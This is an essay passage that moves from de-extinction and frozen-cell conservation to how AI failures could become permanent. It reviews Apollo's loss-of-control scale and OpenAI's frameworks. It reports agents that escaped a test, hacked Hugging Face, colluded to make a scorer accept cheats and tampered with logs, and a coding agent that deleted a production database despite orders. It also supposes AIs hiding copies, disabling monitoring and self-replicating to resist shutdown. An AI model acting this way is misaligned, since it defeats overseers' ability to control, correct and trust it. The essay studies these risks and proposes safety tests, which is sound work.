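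Its other projects face similar gaps. So little dodo DNA survives that the company is using AI to fill in the missing parts, Kluger (2026) reports in *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo*. A model may suggest a plausible sequence, but nobody can check it against a living dodo. In *Scientists Are Using 3D Printing To Try And Bring Back Extinct Animals*, Greenbaum (2026) reports that Colossal has also built an artificial egg that might help hatch a dodo or a moa, a giant extinct bird from New Zealand. Coyne writes that the company has postponed its first mammoth from 2028 to about 2030.

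The canid specialists worry that talk of reversing extinction will make people less willing to prevent it. *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard* (2026) tested this by asking people about projects likely to wipe out a species. A promise to bring the species back later did not make them more willing to accept its loss. But people who believed the revival would succeed were more accepting, so the risk could grow if the technology starts to look convincing.

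### What frozen cells can restore

Living cells preserve much more than a list of genes. In 1999 Spanish scientists froze skin cells from the last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees. RexMolón's *¿Es posible resucitar especies extintas?* recounts that a clone was born in 2003, three years after the bucardo died out, but its lungs were malformed and it died within minutes. Even a healthy clone could not have founded a population, because the cells came from one female and nobody had stored any from a male.

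Frozen cells have worked better for a species that still exists. Until recently, every living black-footed ferret descended from seven animals. In 1988, scientists had frozen cells from another ferret, Willa, which left no living descendants. They cloned her, and in 2024 one of the clones gave birth to healthy young. The clone could breed because other ferrets were still alive, and her young brought Willa's lost genes back into the species.

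*Genome engineering in biodiversity conservation and restoration*, some of whose authors work for Colossal, proposes using stored samples in this way for other species, because ordinary conservation cannot recover lost genetic variety. In June 2026 the US government and Colossal announced plans for a store covering more than 2,300 endangered species (Phelan 2026, *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*). The store could become the company's most useful contribution to conservation if it holds living cells from many individuals and people also protect the animals' habitats.

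People can restore only what someone preserved of an extinct species. Scientists have mapped the thylacine's genome from one of 13 pups preserved in alcohol, Dotson (2026) writes in *Why the controversy over de-extinction risks missing the point*, and have read the great auk's genome from preserved organs. Neither species left living cells. A gene-edited razorbill, the great auk's closest living relative, might one day have some of the auk's genes and perhaps its size, but it would have no great auks to learn from.

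## Which AI failures share the features of permanent harms

Software is unlikely to go extinct as the great auk did, because a developer can store a thousand exact copies of a model. But easy copying also makes a harmful model hard to get rid of, and AI can do damage outside the computer that restoring a backup would not undo. The table compares five kinds of AI failure by how each could become permanent.

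| Failure | Routes to permanence | What reversal would take | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident with a system that people still control | None, unless the damage itself follows one | Stopping the system and restoring what it damaged | Recoverable |
| Leaked weights | Copies that cannot all be recalled | Better defences, since nobody can retrieve the files | The leak is permanent, but the harm may be recoverable |
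| Agents running outside anyone's control | Copies, self-renewal, slow removal | Shutting agents down faster than they copy themselves | Recoverable if people find them quickly |
| Institutions that cannot work without AI | Entrenchment, loss of the original skills, perhaps a crossed threshold | Rebuilding skills while services keep running | Permanent by price |
| AI that has disempowered humanity | Potentially all six | Overcoming AI that can prevent the attempt | Impossible to reverse while AI keeps its power |

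### From accidents to disempowerment

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe an accident in which a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after people had told it to change nothing. People could still stop the agent, so recovery depended on whether anyone had kept a backup. Other accidents could do lasting damage even if people switched the AI off at once. For example, if an AI running laboratory equipment released a virus, the virus would keep spreading.

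Such accidents may also be frequent. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to respond. Jackson expects each AI accident to cost millions to billions of dollars, far less than a national catastrophe. A society could recover from each accident and still lose more from them in total than it gained from AI.

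Leaked weights are permanent in the narrower sense that nobody can recall the files. The harm would be recoverable if defenders regularly neutralised a leaked model's abilities within months, but not if someone used the model to make a virus that became established in the population.

An AI agent outside anyone's control might rent or steal computers and start copies of itself. Suppose each running agent starts $c$ copies a day and people take $T$ days to find and stop it. Each agent starts $cT$ copies on average, so the number of agents grows if $cT$ is above 1. At one copy a month, each agent starts about 0.23 copies if people stop it after a week, and the agents die out. If people take two months, each agent starts two copies, and the number grows. How quickly people find and stop the agents can therefore determine whether this failure is recoverable, just as how quickly trappers remove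 released animals determines whether the population grows or shrinks.

Dependence on AI is more like dependence on cars. It can last without anything multiplying, and people could stop if they accepted what they would lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not count delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment as long as people have a realistic way to reverse it. They may still have the power to decide, an alternative to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Of these, the alternative may disappear first, as people lose the skills they would need to manage without the AI.

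Disempowerment also removes people's power to decide. Once AI has what Carlsmith calls a decisive strategic advantage, any recovery depends on what the AI does. It could keep copies of itself, repair its own computers and control services that people need to live. None of the historical cases combined all of these features.

### How Apollo and OpenAI rank failures

Some classifications of AI risks leave out reversibility. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven dimensions, and reversibility is not one of them, although two earlier schemes it cites do include it.

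Stix and colleagues come closer to the distinction between severe and permanent harm. They rank failures by severity, meaning how many people a failure affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
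- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They proposed the scale because existing definitions of loss of control disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could cover the wiped database. The *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes that case.

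To place failures on the scale, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, which they converted into a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100 points. The "deviation" category covers costs up to about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That threshold is adapted from one the US government used for cyberattacks of national importance. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, so none is a deviation.

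The scale has a serious weakness as a guide to permanence, because Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They reason that harms usually cost more when they take longer to stop. But a $10 trillion disaster scores 88 for persistence whether the economy recovers in five years or never. The extinction of the great auk would score low because it cost the economy little.

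Their definition of persistence also concerns stopping a harm, which they compare to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. It therefore measures control better than recovery. The scale does not cover disempowerment, the last failure in the table, because they consider it too uncertain.

OpenAI considers permanence when deciding which dangerous abilities to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires an ability to meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". This means that people would feel severe harm immediately, or that it would be "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

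The word "or" makes this criterion broader than permanence. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people by shutting down hospitals would meet it even if the hospitals reopened a week later, but a slow harm that people could still remedy might not. Leaded petrol would probably not have met it in 1925, because drivers felt no immediate harm and refiners could still stop adding lead. Growing dependence on AI might not meet it for the same reasons.

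Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The criterion, which Meta proposed first, was the only technical reason he could find for OpenAI to exclude persuasion. He accepts that a company can reasonably exclude harms that people could deal with after they start, but worries that the company will put off work on other dangers until it is too late.

The wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

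OpenAI does not yet track models' ability to copy themselves, gain resources and resist shutdown, the ability that matters most for uncontrolled agents. The framework lists it as a subject for research. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, does include tiers for loss of control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but a model in the highest one "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Such a model could turn uncontrolled agents from a recoverable failure into a permanent one.

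### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

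According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to be isolated used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. But the agents ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The company paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and later suspended some training for two weeks.

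OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false; if they can't, they must pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself fails. If everything works, the response takes about an hour. An agent that copied itself once a month would probably leave no copies in that time, but one that copied itself every half hour would leave two.

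Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what motivated the agents in the worst cases, ideally with outside researchers.

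The known damage from the Hugging Face break-in would make it a deviation on Apollo's scale. The incident is good evidence that a developer can stop today's agents when they run on its own computers, but much weaker evidence about stronger AI. The OpenAI agents were trying to cheat on a test, which does not require surviving a shutdown, so pausing them did not show whether an AI could prevent one. Astra was not involved in the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and the software used to control it may also have flaws.

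### A harm that could plan ahead

A misaligned AI might expect people to try to remove it, and could prepare by hiding copies of itself or behaving well until it was hard to replace. None of the substances or organisms in the historical cases planned against their removal. Chlorine in the stratosphere does not react to treaties, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics but cannot foresee which one a doctor will prescribe next.

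People who profited from past harms planned ahead to avoid control, which makes them the closest precedent for an AI that does the same. The lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product, and Soviet whalers hid most of their catch. Both delayed effective control for years, but neither prevented it permanently. However, they were no more intelligent than their regulators, and they needed customers. A superintelligence might not have either limitation.

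Researchers could test for this difference in a sealed system by giving a model a reason to avoid shutdown and a realistic way to do so. If capable models repeatedly accepted shutdown when they believed nobody was watching, people could be more confident that they could remove an uncontrolled agent. If a model hid a copy of its weights or disabled its monitoring before shutdown, an uncontrolled agent would be closer to the permanent harms. A bad result would be more informative than a good one, because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

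Severe failures might not involve planning. Stix and colleagues point out that even if developers had solved alignment, an ordinary malfunction could also cause loss of control if an AI had enough access to important systems. They recommend giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, which would make a malfunction more likely to be recoverable.

### Computers that people can switch off

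Cane toads can find food across much of northern Australia, but the largest AI models need expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in buildings with known owners. People can stop such a model without finding every copy, because a copy on an unplugged drive cannot run.

Software is also easier to replace than most of what past technologies damaged. A company can wipe an infected computer and reinstall its programs, but a surgeon cannot remove asbestos fibres from a lung. Governments also have some legal power to act. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to order a company to withdraw a model from its market, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). Such an order would not stop an agent running on stolen computers.

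*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. An agent spread across thousands of hacked machines would be harder to find than one in a single data centre. If hospitals and power grids relied on the data centre running the agent, switching it off could kill people, and a government might hesitate. Dependence on AI could make uncontrolled agents much harder to remove, even if people still had the technical ability to do it.

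Companies could measure the first problem with a drill in which they release a harmless self-copying program across computers whose owners have agreed to take part, without telling the defenders where it is. If the defenders regularly removed copies faster than new ones appeared, they could probably also eliminate uncontrolled agents of similar ability. If copies kept returning after each clean-up, such agents would replace their losses as released animals do.

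To test its dependence on AI, a hospital or tax office could work without it for a week each year and record how long it took to restore normal service. If recovery took longer each year, that would show the dependence was becoming permanent because it was too expensive to reverse. The clearest sign that dependence had become disempowerment would be that no one could enforce a lawful decision to withdraw AI from an important task.

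### Disasters that leave no historians

People can study only disasters that left someone to study them, so the record has a gap. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap the "anthropic shadow", where "anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need to exist.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 10% chance of a disaster that kills everyone half the time. A hundred planets suffer the disaster, and 50 of them lose all their people. Of the 950 planets that still have historians, 50 have the disaster in their records. That is 5.3%, only about half the true rate. If $P$ is the chance of the disaster and $Q$ is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a record of it is

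$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

As a disaster becomes deadlier, this share falls towards zero. On this view, a history without fatal disasters is poor evidence that they are unlikely.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this gap does not bias estimates of risk in the way proponents of the idea claim. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence about the risk. In the philosopher John Leslie's example, a prisoner who survives a large firing squad reasonably concludes that the marksmen probably meant to miss, even though he could not have concluded anything if he had died.

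The same reasoning applies to a series of crises. If each of ten crises had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be about one in a thousand. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of surviving them all would be about 90%. Survivors therefore have reason to favour the lower estimate of the risk. Someone who treats survival as guaranteed because only survivors can ask the question ignores that evidence.

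This dispute matters more for nuclear war than for AI takeover. People have survived about eighty years with nuclear weapons, which may be evidence about the risk. They have no comparable experience with AI that could disempower everyone, so neither side has a record of survival to interpret.

A simpler selection effect does apply to AI. People were still around to help the ozone layer, the cod and the condor recover, so those recoveries are not evidence of how often humanity would recover from losing control of its own future.

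Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence, because people survive to record them. An agent getting past every safeguard but the last would be a strong warning, even if it did no damage. If people kept stopping increasingly capable agents at the first safeguard, they would have more reason to expect to contain the next one, provided it was not much more capable than the agents before it.
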